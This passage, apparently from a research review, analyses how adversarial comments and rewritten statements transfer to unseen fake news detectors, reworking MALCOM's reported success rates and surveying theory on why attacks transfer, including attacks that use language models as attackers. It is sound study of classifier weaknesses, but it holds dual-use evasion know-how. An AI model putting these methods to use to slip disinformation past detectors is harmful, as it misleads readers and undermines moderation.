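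This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. A surrogate can have quirks that affect every input in the same way, and averaging would not remove them. Wallace and colleagues found signs of this in triggers for models that answer questions about a paragraph. Removing any word from a trigger made it less effective against the model they had built it on, but removing certain words made it more effective against another model. For "why" questions, success rose from 49.7% to 72.9%. They found the best words to remove by querying the second model, which a no-query attacker could not do. Still, the result means that some of the words had worked only on the original model, even though the search had averaged over many paragraphs. In MALCOM's tests, universal triggers lost more of their success on unseen detectors than any other method, despite learning from many examples.

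MALCOM transferred best, but it differs from the editing methods in too many ways to tell why. It writes the whole comment, while HotFlip and TextBugger change one word of an existing comment. Its generator also learned the style of the training comments, and it can use its full vocabulary, while the triggers were limited to 30 words per topic. Training the same generator on 100, 1,000 and 4,000 articles and comparing how well the comments transfer would be a cleaner test of the effect of training set size, but Le and colleagues trained it only on the full training set.

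## How often the text fooled unseen fake news detectors

Le and colleagues tested transfer on the five targets trained on the same data as the surrogate. One of these was a recurrent network with the same design as the surrogate but trained separately. The test set held about 480 GossipCop articles and 550 PHEME items, and the attack always aimed for the label "real". They treated every article as newly published, which is the easiest case for an attacker because the malicious comment was the only comment the detector received.

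The table gives the share of successes, averaged over three runs. The average for the five targets weights them equally.

| Method | GossipCop: surrogate | five targets | lowest to highest | PHEME: surrogate | five targets | lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.6% | 54.5% | 50–65% | 53.3% | 54.0% | 50–61% |
| CopyCat | 49.7% | 72.5% | 67–80% | 78.4% | 74.6% | 64–82% |
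| HotFlip | 80.3% | 82.0% | 77–87% | 95.8% | 81.9% | 71–88% |
| Universal triggers | 92.9% | 77.0% | 72–82% | 95.1% | 77.2% | 73–78% |
| TextBugger | 74.9% | 76.7% | 74–83% | 97.5% | 81.7% | 71–87% |
| MALCOM, no style part | 98.6% | 92.1% | 88–97% | 100% | 92.6% | 87–97% |
| MALCOM | 98.1% | 92.1% | 88–96% | 96.6% | 86.5% | 76–89% |

MALCOM had the highest success rate against every target detector in both datasets, with or without its style part. Its average across the ten pairs of target and dataset was 89%, which Le and colleagues round to 90% in their abstract. Including the style part did not lower the success rate on the GossipCop targets, but lowered it by six percentage points on the PHEME targets.

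They also write that MALCOM works especially well on the text-only CSI and dEFEND, averaging 91% on GossipCop and 85% on PHEME. The 85% doesn't match their own scores, which average 82%. On PHEME, dEFEND was the hardest target, at 76%.

### What the percentages count

The baseline row is the odd thing in this table. Without any attack, the targets already "succeed" more than half the time.

The percentages cover all articles that the detector would have labelled correctly without the malicious comment, and these seem to include real articles. A real article that the detector labels "real" both with and without the comment would then count as a successful attack.

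Suppose a test set has 60 real and 40 fake articles, and a detector classifies 46 of the real ones and 30 of the fake ones correctly, so its accuracy is 76%. An attacker then posts comments that change half of all its "fake" verdicts to "real".

- By MALCOM's measure, the pool is the 76 correctly labelled articles. Afterwards 46 + 15 = 61 of them carry the label "real", a success rate of 80%.
- An attacker who wants to shield fake stories cares about the 30 that the detector had caught. Of these, 15 now get through, which is 50%.
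- The detector's accuracy falls only from 76% to 68%, because the same comments also rescue 7 of the 14 real articles it had wrongly called fake.

So one attack can score 80%, 50% or 8 points, depending on who does the counting. Fortunately, MALCOM's measure can be converted into the second one if the baseline is known. With $A$ for the reported success rate and $B$ for the baseline,

$$g = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

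is the net share of the remaining articles that the attack moved to "real". In the example, $B$ is 46/76, and the formula gives back the 50%.

Le and colleagues never define their baseline. It probably shows the detectors' results with the articles' real comments, or with some ordinary comment in place of the malicious one. It can hardly show their results with no comments, because the text-only CSI takes only comments as input. Without any, it would give every article the same label and score either 0% or 100% in each run, and three such runs can't average 51.6%, its baseline on GossipCop. Because the baseline is uncertain and the formula assumes that both rows cover the same articles, the corrected figures below are estimates.

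The formula lowers MALCOM's score from 92% to 83% on the GossipCop targets and from 86% to 71% on the PHEME targets. Even so, most of the articles a detector would have called fake were classified as real. MALCOM's corrected score on the surrogate is 97% for GossipCop and 93% for PHEME, so it loses 14 and 22 points in transfer, compared with 6 and 10 points in the raw scores. Against dEFEND on PHEME, its corrected score is 47%.

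The baseline also helps to rule out the possibility that any comment under an empty article would have fooled the detectors. On the surrogate, the generator that had only learned to imitate commenters scored within three points of the baseline on both datasets, so an ordinary-looking comment by itself apparently had little or no effect. Le and colleagues did not run this check on the five targets, where it would also be useful.

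### What the surrogate adds to a copied comment

CopyCat is a better comparison than the baseline for measuring transfer. It never uses the surrogate, so its success can't come from transfer between models. It reached 72% and 75% on the unseen targets, or 39% and 45% after the correction. An attacker with the training data but no surrogate could therefore achieve roughly half of MALCOM's corrected success on GossipCop and more than half on PHEME.

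The next table gives the difference in percentage points between each method's raw score and CopyCat's. The three editing methods all start from CopyCat's comment, so their difference is what the surrogate's guidance added. MALCOM writes its own comments, so its difference also includes any effect of the generator itself.

| Method | GossipCop: surrogate | five targets | PHEME: surrogate | five targets |
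|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | +31 | +10 | +17 | +7 |
| Universal triggers | +43 | +5 | +17 | +3 |
| TextBugger | +25 | +4 | +19 | +7 |
| MALCOM | +48 | +20 | +18 | +12 |

Most of the editing methods' gains on the surrogate did not transfer to the targets. The drop was most extreme for universal triggers. On GossipCop, searching for trigger words raised the success rate by 43 points on the surrogate and 5 on the targets. Against TextCNN on GossipCop and CSI on PHEME, adding the trigger before the copied comment made it slightly less effective than the comment alone.

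Triggers transferred poorly, but the test was not quite fair to them because the search could only choose from 30 words typical of the article's topic, and such words are not necessarily associated with real news. If few of them were, the search may have had to rely on quirks of the surrogate, which it evidently found, since it still fooled the surrogate more than 90% of the time. Triggers with a free choice of words might transfer better, but they would also be easier to spot.

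HotFlip and TextBugger both score about 15 points lower on unseen targets than on the surrogate they were built against on PHEME, but about two points higher on GossipCop. Le and colleagues' statement that both attacks, like universal triggers, drop significantly on unseen targets is therefore true for PHEME but not for GossipCop.

The edits probably did not work better on the targets than on the surrogate they were made for. The GossipCop surrogate was harder to push towards "real" than the targets were, with a baseline of 41.6% against 54.5%. After the correction, HotFlip and TextBugger both lost effectiveness in transfer, a little on GossipCop and a lot on PHEME. On GossipCop, HotFlip fell from 66% to 61% and TextBugger from 57% to 49%. On PHEME, HotFlip fell from 91% to 61% and TextBugger from 95% to 60%.

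CopyCat's scores suggest how much two detectors can differ by chance. On GossipCop it succeeded 50% of the time on the surrogate and 69% on the target with the same design. Le and colleagues don't explain this gap or report the spread between runs. The sample is also modest. A GossipCop detector that is right 70% of the time leaves about 335 test articles to count, and a success rate of 80% on 335 articles has a margin of error of about four points either way. MALCOM's 10-point lead over HotFlip on the GossipCop targets is outside that margin, and it recurs on every target. Most of the differences between HotFlip, TextBugger and triggers don't support a ranking.

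### Articles that already have comments

A real attacker will often comment after other people have. Le and colleagues tested this situation on GossipCop with up to 20 existing comments per article, and varied the number of malicious comments in proportion.

On the surrogate, MALCOM kept its success rate at 80% or more with two malicious comments for every five existing ones, or eight on an article with 20 comments. Universal triggers, the next best method, needed one malicious comment for every existing one to do the same.

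On unseen detectors, MALCOM's success kept rising with the number of existing comments, as long as the ratio of malicious to existing comments was above two in five. More comments did little for the other attacks. At a fixed ratio, the number of malicious comments grows with the number of existing ones, even though existing comments should dilute the attack. At three in five, an article with five comments gets three malicious ones and an article with 20 gets 12. If MALCOM's comments carry patterns that the unseen detectors have also learned, their effects would add up.

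An attacker needs several accounts, or one conspicuous account, to post eight or twelve comments. The attacker may also have to post early, because a detector that reads only an article's first ten comments will miss any malicious comment after the tenth.

### Making real news look fake

The same generator can be trained to make detectors flag real stories as fake. Le and colleagues report success rates of about 92% on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME, but only for white-box attacks. Their abstract gives the average, 93.5%, in a sentence about fooling five detectors, so it is easy to mistake for a transfer result. They report no success rate for this attack on unseen detectors.

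If the surrogate labels 41.6% of the GossipCop pool "real" without an attack, it must label the other 58.4% "fake", which is the baseline for an attacker who wants "fake". Correcting for the baseline would give a rate of about 81% on GossipCop and 91% on PHEME.

### Real comments chosen through a surrogate

Carefully chosen comments should do better than CopyCat's randomly chosen ones, which already do well. The workshop paper *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* found early signs of this against dEFEND, with its selected comments beating its own version of CopyCat in most cases. Koren and colleagues developed the idea and, in a 2024 extended abstract, added surrogates.

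They used GossipCop and PolitiFact, the political half of FakeNewsNet, and followed MALCOM's procedure for preparing the data and training the models. The targets were dEFEND, TextCNN and a detector based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. For every comment $c$ under an article $a$, they measured how far that comment alone moves a detector:

$$I(c,a) = f(a,\{c\}) - f(a,\varnothing)$$

Here $f$ is the detector's confidence that the article is fake, first with $c$ as the only comment and then with no comments. A negative value means the comment makes its own article look more real. To help a fake story avoid detection, the attacker collects comments from real stories, keeps those with a clearly negative influence, and posts one, either topical or generic, under the fake story.

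In the no-query version of the attack, a surrogate supplies $f$. Koren and colleagues tried RoBERTa, TextCNN and a recurrent network as the surrogate. The comment then has to remain effective when it is moved from its own article to a different one and from the surrogate to the target.

According to the abstract of Koren and colleagues' 2025 article in the *International Journal of Data Science and Analytics*, the adversarial text did fool unseen fake news detectors. Comments chosen through a surrogate classifier performed at least comparably to CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases, and sometimes better. The abstract has no percentages.

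Their success rate is the share of correctly labelled articles for which the detector changes its prediction. An article that already has the wanted label can't count as a success, so this rate corresponds to the 50% in the example above, not the 80%. This makes the comparison more convincing than MALCOM's own measure would have. However, RoBERTa and TextCNN appear both as surrogates and as targets, so in some pairings the surrogate and target had the same design.

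The attacker in these tests has the dataset that the detectors were trained on. Koren and colleagues did not test the attack without it, so their evidence that shared data matters is indirect. They found that choosing comments from the shared dataset works about as well as using a trained generator. This fits with CopyCat's strong results and suggests that much of the attack's effectiveness comes from the comments that the attacker and the target have in common.

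They also found that attacks work better on articles without earlier comments, where the detectors are less accurate to begin with. All of MALCOM's main transfer scores come from such articles. TextCNN, the least accurate target at 69%, was the easiest to fool. The other two were both more than 80% accurate, and dEFEND was harder to fool than RoBERTa. Accuracy doesn't fully explain these differences, since in MALCOM's GossipCop results the convolutional network was more accurate than TextCNN but more easily fooled.

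### Comments written by language models

Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, use the same three targets as the Koren study and have a language model write the comments. They use SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's output, to find words that push towards "real" or "fake". The language model then writes a natural-sounding comment containing these words. They describe their results as competitive with MALCOM, CopyCat and retrieved comments, with higher success rates.

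According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, the influential words came from a BERT surrogate. The summary also breaks down the success rates by target and direction, but these figures are second-hand and may contain errors.

| Target | Fake turned to real | Real turned to fake |
|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 100% | 1.4% |
| dEFEND | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| RoBERTa | 3.5% | 20.6% |

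If the figures are right, the 100% is less impressive than it looks. A detector that always flips from fake to real and almost never from real to fake is probably labeling every article real whenever a comment is present. Fooling it wouldn't require carefully chosen words. Averaging the two directions would hide this.

The other two rows show how MALCOM's measure can mislead. With a baseline like that of the GossipCop targets, an attack that changed only 3.6% of dEFEND's "fake" verdicts to "real" would still have a 56% success rate.

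The 3.6% is also hard to reconcile with MALCOM's corrected success rate of 75% against dEFEND on GossipCop. Differences in the detectors' accuracy and in the number of existing comments could each explain part of the gap. Because the comparison is between different attacks, it doesn't show how much the attacker's training data matters.

Tong and colleagues count flips in both directions together, so their 21 to 28% can't be set against either column.

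### Altered statements tested offline

An attacker may control the text of a news item, not just the comments. In *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems*, Batool, Canino and colleagues (2024) altered short political statements from LIAR. They ran five standard attacks, including TextBugger, against a surrogate on their own computer until a version fooled it, then sent that version to the target once. The surrogates were simple models: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest. The target was a small neural network.

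Between 30% and 87% of the statements fooled the surrogate, depending on the attack and the surrogate used, but the unseen detector's accuracy fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

Part of this gap comes from how the effect was measured. Batool and colleagues computed the target's accuracy on the whole test set, including all the statements that had failed to fool the surrogate. TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms, fooled the surrogates on 53% of statements on average and lowered the target's accuracy by 9.3 points. If the whole loss comes from the altered statements, accuracy on those fell by about 18 points, still a much smaller effect than MALCOM's.

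The attack that fooled the surrogates most often did the least damage to the target. Input reduction, which deletes words that matter little until the classifier changes its answer, fooled the surrogates on 71% of statements but lowered the target's accuracy by only 3 points. By the same arithmetic, accuracy on the altered statements alone fell by about 4 points.

The target was also a bad detector. Before any attack, it got 57% of the statements right on a task with two possible answers, compared with 61 to 62% for the surrogates. When such a detector changes its output, the new label is right nearly as often as the old one was, so accuracy falls by less than the share of outputs that changed.

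Batool and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about the target's training set, but the surrogate and target in their experiment both used data from LIAR. To make the test more realistic, they gave the two models different ways of turning words into numbers. They did not compare different amounts of shared data, so the weak transfer does not show that sharing a dataset fails to help. Their targets, surrogates and kind of attack all differ from MALCOM's.

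The study shows that the attack needs few queries. Building an altered statement took between 21 and 104 queries on average, depending on the attack, and all of them went to the surrogate, so the platform received only one post.

### No-query attacks without shared training data

Some recent attacks assume that the attacker does not have the target's training data. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) train the surrogate on a different dataset for the same task. The surrogate is the language model GPT-2 with one small added layer, and they train only that layer. The attack keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2 rewrite the rest, steered by the surrogate's gradients. The attack makes one attempt per text, which succeeds if the target labels the original correctly and the new version wrongly.

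The tests covered several kinds of harmful text, including disinformation. Success rates were 0.7% and 5.1% on two spam email datasets, but 43.3% and 54.6% on two datasets for detecting sensitive information. None of the rival methods exceeded 10% on any of these four datasets, though most could see the target's output and query it up to ten times.

The high success rates may overstate how often the target classifier was wrong, because rewriting half a text can change what it says. If the sensitive information was in the second half and GPT-2 replaced it, the target may be right to change its answer. The success rate can be read as an error rate only after checking that the original labels still apply. Comment attacks like MALCOM avoid this problem because they leave the article, and therefore its true label, unchanged.

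The gap between MALCOM's 92% with shared data and these results without it may not be due to the data. Le and colleagues always shared data between surrogate and target, and Na and colleagues never did, so neither study tested the effect of sharing it. The task alone can also make a large difference, as results within one study ranged from 0.7% to 54.6%.

With large language models, an attacker doesn't need a labelled dataset. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as both detectors and attackers, without special training for the task. The detector explains why it judged a LIAR statement fake, the attacker rewrites the statement to remove that reason while keeping the meaning, and the process repeats up to eight times. When Llama played both roles, the attack succeeded on all the LIAR statements that the model had first classified correctly.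 With GPT-4o in both roles, it succeeded on 65%.

These rates depend on queries, so they are not transfer rates. Sultana and colleagues then tested transfer by saving the rewritten statements and running them on a different classifier without querying it beforehand. They report strong transfer across the tasks they tried. Their fake news target had recognised 100% of the unaltered fake items, but that figure seems to cover fake items only. A classifier that labels every statement fake would also score 100%, so this kind of test also needs the target's accuracy on real statements.

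Attacks on hate speech detectors lost much more of their success between surrogate and target than MALCOM's did. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), attackers trained BERT and RoBERTa surrogates with the help of a separate dataset. Their text fooled the surrogates 90 to 100% of the time and the real targets 21 to 53% of the time, depending on the pair. This experiment also did not vary the amount of shared training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) did compare transfer by shared training data, across 60 detectors of faked images, and found more transfer between those that shared it.

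## Why models trained on the same data make the same mistakes

A surrogate and a target trained on the same labelled articles tend to learn the same accidental links between words and labels. Text that exploits such a link in the surrogate will often fool the target too. How often this happens depends on more than the number of links the two models share.

### An invented example

Suppose corpus A has 100 fake and 100 real news items. The word "insider" occurs in 30 of the fake items and 10 of the real ones, while "official" occurs in 10 fake and 30 real. Each word has a word–label correlation, meaning that it tends to occur with one label in this training set, even though neither word makes a story true or false.

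A simple word-counting detector could give each word the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{\text{share of fake items containing the word}}{\text{share of real items containing the word}}$$

"Insider" then gets a weight of $\ln(0.30/0.10) = +1.10$ and "official" gets −1.10. The detector adds up the weights of the words in an article and labels it fake if the total is above zero. A total of zero corresponds to a 0.5 probability that the article is fake, and a total of +1.5 to about 0.82.

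An attacker trains a word-counting surrogate on dataset A and picks a fake article that contains "insider" and scores +1.50. Swapping "insider" for "official" lowers the score by 2.20, to −0.70, so the surrogate labels the article real. A second word-counting detector trained on A has the same weights, so it also labels the altered article real.

In corpus B, each of the two words occurs in 20 of the 100 fake items and 20 of the 100 real ones, so a detector trained on B gives both words a weight of zero. If the article's other words give it a score of +1.5 on this detector, the score is still +1.5 after the swap and the attack fails.

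If the target trains on a mixture, with a share $s$ of its items from A and the rest from B, the two weights become $\pm\ln\frac{2+s}{2-s}$, and the swap lowers the score by $2\ln\frac{2+s}{2-s}$. When half the items come from each corpus, the weights shrink to ±0.51 and the score falls only to +0.48, so the target still labels the item fake. The label flips once A's share passes about 72%.

The 72% threshold depends on the target's margin, which is how far the article's score was from zero before the attack, so it does not apply generally.

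| Target's score before the swap | Share of A needed to flip the label |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 25% |
| +1.0 | 49% |
| +1.5 | 72% |
| +2.0 | 92% |
| above +2.2 | no share is enough |

The closer the target's original score is to the decision threshold, the less training data it needs to share with the surrogate for the attack to work. A quarter can therefore be enough for an article scored near the threshold, while the attack can fail on one scored far from it even if the two models share all their data. The attacker can also swap more words. If a second pair of words had the same counts, swapping both pairs would change the label of the article scored +1.5 once the models shared about 37% of their data.

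The two detectors need training data with the same word counts, but not necessarily the same articles. A corpus C with none of A's articles but the same counts would produce the same weights. Training-data overlap is therefore a rough proxy for similarity in word counts, and it works best when the unshared articles come from a different kind of source.

### How the surrogate's gradient carries over

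A similar calculation works for neural detectors, which don't add up fixed word weights, if the change to the input is small. Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived it for classifiers in general in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the input. These gradients describe how fast each model's loss on the correct label rises as each part of the input changes.

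For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the target's loss rises by roughly $\delta \cdot g_T$. The attacker would like to make this as large as possible but cannot see $g_T$. The best available substitute is the change that most raises the surrogate's loss. If the change may have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, that means going the full distance in the direction of the surrogate's gradient:

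$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S\rVert}$$

Putting this into the expression for the target gives

$$\Delta\ell_T \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker uses $g_T$ itself, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\lVert g_T\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. At zero the attack does nothing to the target, and below zero it makes the target more certain of the right answer.

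The other factor, $\lVert g_T\rVert$, does not depend on the surrogate. A target with large gradients reacts strongly to small changes in its input. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised targets, whose training penalises large weights, had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. They warn that this comparison holds only within one type of model, so a support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to fool.

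The invented example shows why both factors matter. For "insider" and "official", every mixture that contains some of A gives weights in the same direction as the surrogate's, so the cosine is always 1. Diluting A with B shrinks the target's weights, and the attack fails because they are too small. The margin matters too, because the loss must rise enough to cross the threshold.

The surrogate's stability matters as well. Suppose the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of articles from the same source. If its loss on the altered text changed a lot, the attack was probably exploiting something peculiar to the first sample. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the surrogate's loss over different training sets:

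$$V = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell_S^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell_S\big]^2$$

Here $D$ is the surrogate's training set and $\ell_S$ is the surrogate's loss on the attacked item. Simpler surrogates have lower variance, and adversarial text written against them tends to transfer better.

They tested these ideas on pictures of the digits 8 and 9, training the target on 5,900 pictures and the surrogate on 5,900 others, and repeated the experiment ten times. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had more similar adversarial examples, and the transferred attack came closer to matching the white-box one. Simple surrogates trained on a fifth of the surrogate data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so a small amount of similar data can be enough for digits.

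This account is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because an attacker without access to the target can't compute $g_T$ and so doesn't know the cosine until the attack is over. The formula also doesn't explain why two gradients should point the same way. Possible reasons include shared training data and a shared pretrained model.

### When the edits are whole words

The derivation assumes a small change, but a word swap is not small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with malware detectors that look at the sequence of commands a program sends to the operating system. Replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads a file, or with one that writes somewhere else, is not a small change in the way that darkening a pixel is.

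Text classifiers represent each word as a vector of numbers, so an attacker can still use HotFlip's estimate. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors of the old and new words, the target's loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta\ell_T \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_T,$$

while the attacker has chosen $b$ to make $(e_b - e_a)\cdot g_S$ large.

For word edits, the overall angle between the two models' gradients matters less than whether both models respond similarly to the few words the attacker picks. Two detectors could differ on most of the vocabulary and still both respond to "insider", while an attack could fail between detectors that differ on little besides the word the surrogate ranks highest. If each detector has learned its own word vectors, the gradients are in different coordinates, but the models' rankings of the possible swaps can still be compared. Gradients also give a rougher estimate of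 the effect of a word swap than of a pixel change, because a model's response can change quite nonlinearly between one word and the next.

The closest test that Demontis and colleagues ran used Android malware. They described each app by whether it had each of 5,000 features, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. They chose the features whose frequency differed most between malicious and legitimate apps, the same kind of difference that "insider" has in corpus A. The attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any, since removing one might break the malware. Someone posting a malicious comment can likewise add text but not remove any.

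The main findings held up on malware, except for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Random forests were easy to fool on digits because the attack changed almost every pixel a little. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On malware, the attack changed only a few features, and most trees checked none of them. A detector that bases its decision on many separate cues should resist word edits for the same reason.

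### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that data contains many patterns that really do predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Ordinary training rewards anything predictive, so independently trained models should learn some of the same patterns. An attack that reverses those patterns works on all the models that learned them.

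Formally, a feature $\phi$ is any function that turns an input into a number. With $y=+1$ for fake and $y=-1$ for real, it is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

which means that it goes with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

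$\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature that passes the first test but not the second "non-robust", meaning fragile.

In corpus A, let $\phi$ be +1 for an item with "insider", −1 for an item with "official" and 0 for an item with neither, and assume that no item has both. The first average is 0.2, so the feature is useful. If the attacker may swap the two words, every item that contains either one ends up pointing the wrong way, and the average drops to −0.4. In corpus B the first average is zero and there is nothing to exploit. (Ilyas and colleagues rescale features first, which doesn't affect the signs.)

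Their main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They took each training image, added a faint distortion that made an ordinary network assign it to a different class, and relabelled the image with that class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

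The new network got 63.3% of the normal photographs right when the new labels were random. In a stricter version, each class always got the label of the next class, so anything visible in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The distortions must have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs, because the network should have learned nothing useful from meaningless noise.

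They also tested the link to transfer by training five network designs on the distorted images from the stricter version. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images, as one would expect if transfer comes from learning the same fragile patterns.

On this account, the patterns belong to the data's source rather than to a particular sample. Two detectors trained on different GossipCop articles should share many weaknesses, because both would learn E! Online's house style. There is much less reason to expect shared weaknesses between a detector trained on GossipCop and one trained on PHEME. An attacker could therefore often make do with a different sample from the same source, which weakens the case for assuming identical training sets.

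People can't see the fragile pattern in the photographs, but a reader can see the word "insider" in a news story. In text, a pattern is fragile because someone can change it without changing whether the story is true.

### Quirks that belong to one model

Nakkiran (2019, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*) showed that shared training data does not guarantee transfer. Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others of the same design on the same photographs, varying only the random starting values, and then searched for distortions that made the target misclassify a photograph while the other ten still classified it correctly.

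Such distortions were easy to find. They fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time. Distortions made in the usual way transferred 52.1% of the time. With another way of limiting the size of the distortion, the transfer rates were 1.7% for these distortions and 82.5% for the usual kind. A network trained on these distortions with shifted labels also learned little of use, getting only 2.5% of the normal photographs right, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on the usual kind of adversarial images.

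Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile features in any reasonable sense. Each image was all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand very large changes to these images, but a network trained until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including wrong ones, changed its answer after a change about ninety times smaller. Nakkiran also objects to the definition of fragile features because it implies that every dataset has them.

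Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They took the result as support, since the examples without useful patterns were the ones that failed to transfer. Both sides agree that an attack can exploit patterns in the data, quirks of one network, or both.

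How much an ordinary attack relies on patterns in the data depends on how large the change is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starts and checked whether an adversarial image changed the copies' combined output as much as a real change of class would. With very faint distortions, a sizeable share of the successful attacks barely changed the copies' output. With stronger distortions, most attacks relied on patterns in the data. This may explain why Szegedy and colleagues' faintest distortions transferred so poorly between networks with different training data.

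In MALCOM's tests, universal triggers lost most of their gain on targets with the same training set. This suggests that attacks on text may not rely mostly on patterns in the data, even though one might expect them to because a word swap is always a fairly large change.

Random starting values also affect which items an attacker can transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 100 targets with the same design and data as their surrogate. They altered each of 1,000 digit images in 100 ways and measured the share of targets that each version fooled. The standard deviation of this share was about 0.18 across all images, but only 0.02 between versions of the same image. The choice of image therefore mattered far more than the choice of distortion. This fits the role of the margin in the invented example, where some articles are closer to the threshold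 than others.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who must not fail, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition, should not count on transfer even with full knowledge of the training data. Someone who posts comments under fake stories loses little when a comment fails, so an attack that works on half the articles may be good enough.

Transferred attacks can be weaker than direct ones even when the surrogate and target share training data. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, includes a speech recognition test with a surrogate trained on the target's own data, differing only in random seed. Attacks built on this surrogate made the target get 45 to 53% of words wrong, depending on the setting, which was about 8 to 9 percentage points lower than with direct attacks.

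Each training set also has its own chance correlations between words and labels. If a word has nothing to do with the label and occurs in only three items of a balanced training set, all three will have the same label a quarter of the time. A few thousand articles contain thousands of rare words, so hundreds of them will look predictive by chance. Detectors trained on the same articles can all learn these correlations, while a detector trained on new articles from the same source would not. This is perhaps the best reason to think that identical training data helps an attacker more than similar data does.

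### What recent theory adds

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) look for the cause inside the network. A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. It gives each concept a direction, and these directions overlap because they can't all be at right angles. Strengthening one concept therefore slightly strengthens or weakens others. An attacker can combine many of these side effects to change the network's answer.

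One explanation is that correlations in the data determine which concepts a network places close together, so networks that learn from similar data pack their concepts in similar ways, with similar side effects. In artificial tasks with controlled packing, attack transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike. The changes made by the attacks also closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

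Stevinson and colleagues used tasks with more classes than the network had numbers in its narrowest layer, for instance 90 classes and 30 numbers. A fake news detector has only two classes, so its final layer doesn't have to fit many classes into few numbers. Earlier layers may face a similar constraint, since an encoder that reduces a whole article to 512 numbers has to fit in a great many concepts. Whether the mechanism Stevinson and colleagues describe explains transfer between text detectors remains an open question.

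*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) both found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate has undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples with their correct labels. This is hard to explain if transfer comes mainly from fragile features, because adversarially trained surrogates rely less on those features. The 2021 paper suggested that models have more of their robust features in common than their fragile ones. The 2025 paper offers a similar explanation. Its adversarially trained image classifiers relied on whole objects, while ordinary ones relied on narrow details that differ between models.

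Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples transfer better from more robust classifiers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they resisted direct attack and found no consistent relation to how well their adversarial examples transferred. But it compared only defended models, so it doesn't show whether they make better surrogates than ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary image classifiers shared almost no sensitivities, while adversarially trained ones consistently shared some, even with different architectures.

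This suggests that some attacks can transfer between fake news detectors that haven't learned the same accidental patterns. A comment saying that a reliable newspaper has confirmed a story is a reasonable sign that the story is real, so any competent detector that uses comments might give it some weight, whatever data it was trained on. MALCOM's transfer scores could include successes of this kind, and an experiment with a single shared training set can't separate them from the rest.

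The type of attack also matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found that a shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The similarities between two detectors therefore seem to help some attacks transfer more than others.

### Attacks from averages, and a counterexample

If shared patterns in the data cause transfer, an attacker should be able to skip the surrogate and work from the data's statistics. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tested this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), using pictures of the digits 3 and 7. Without using a model, they computed the average picture of each digit and shifted each test picture in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's.

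| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

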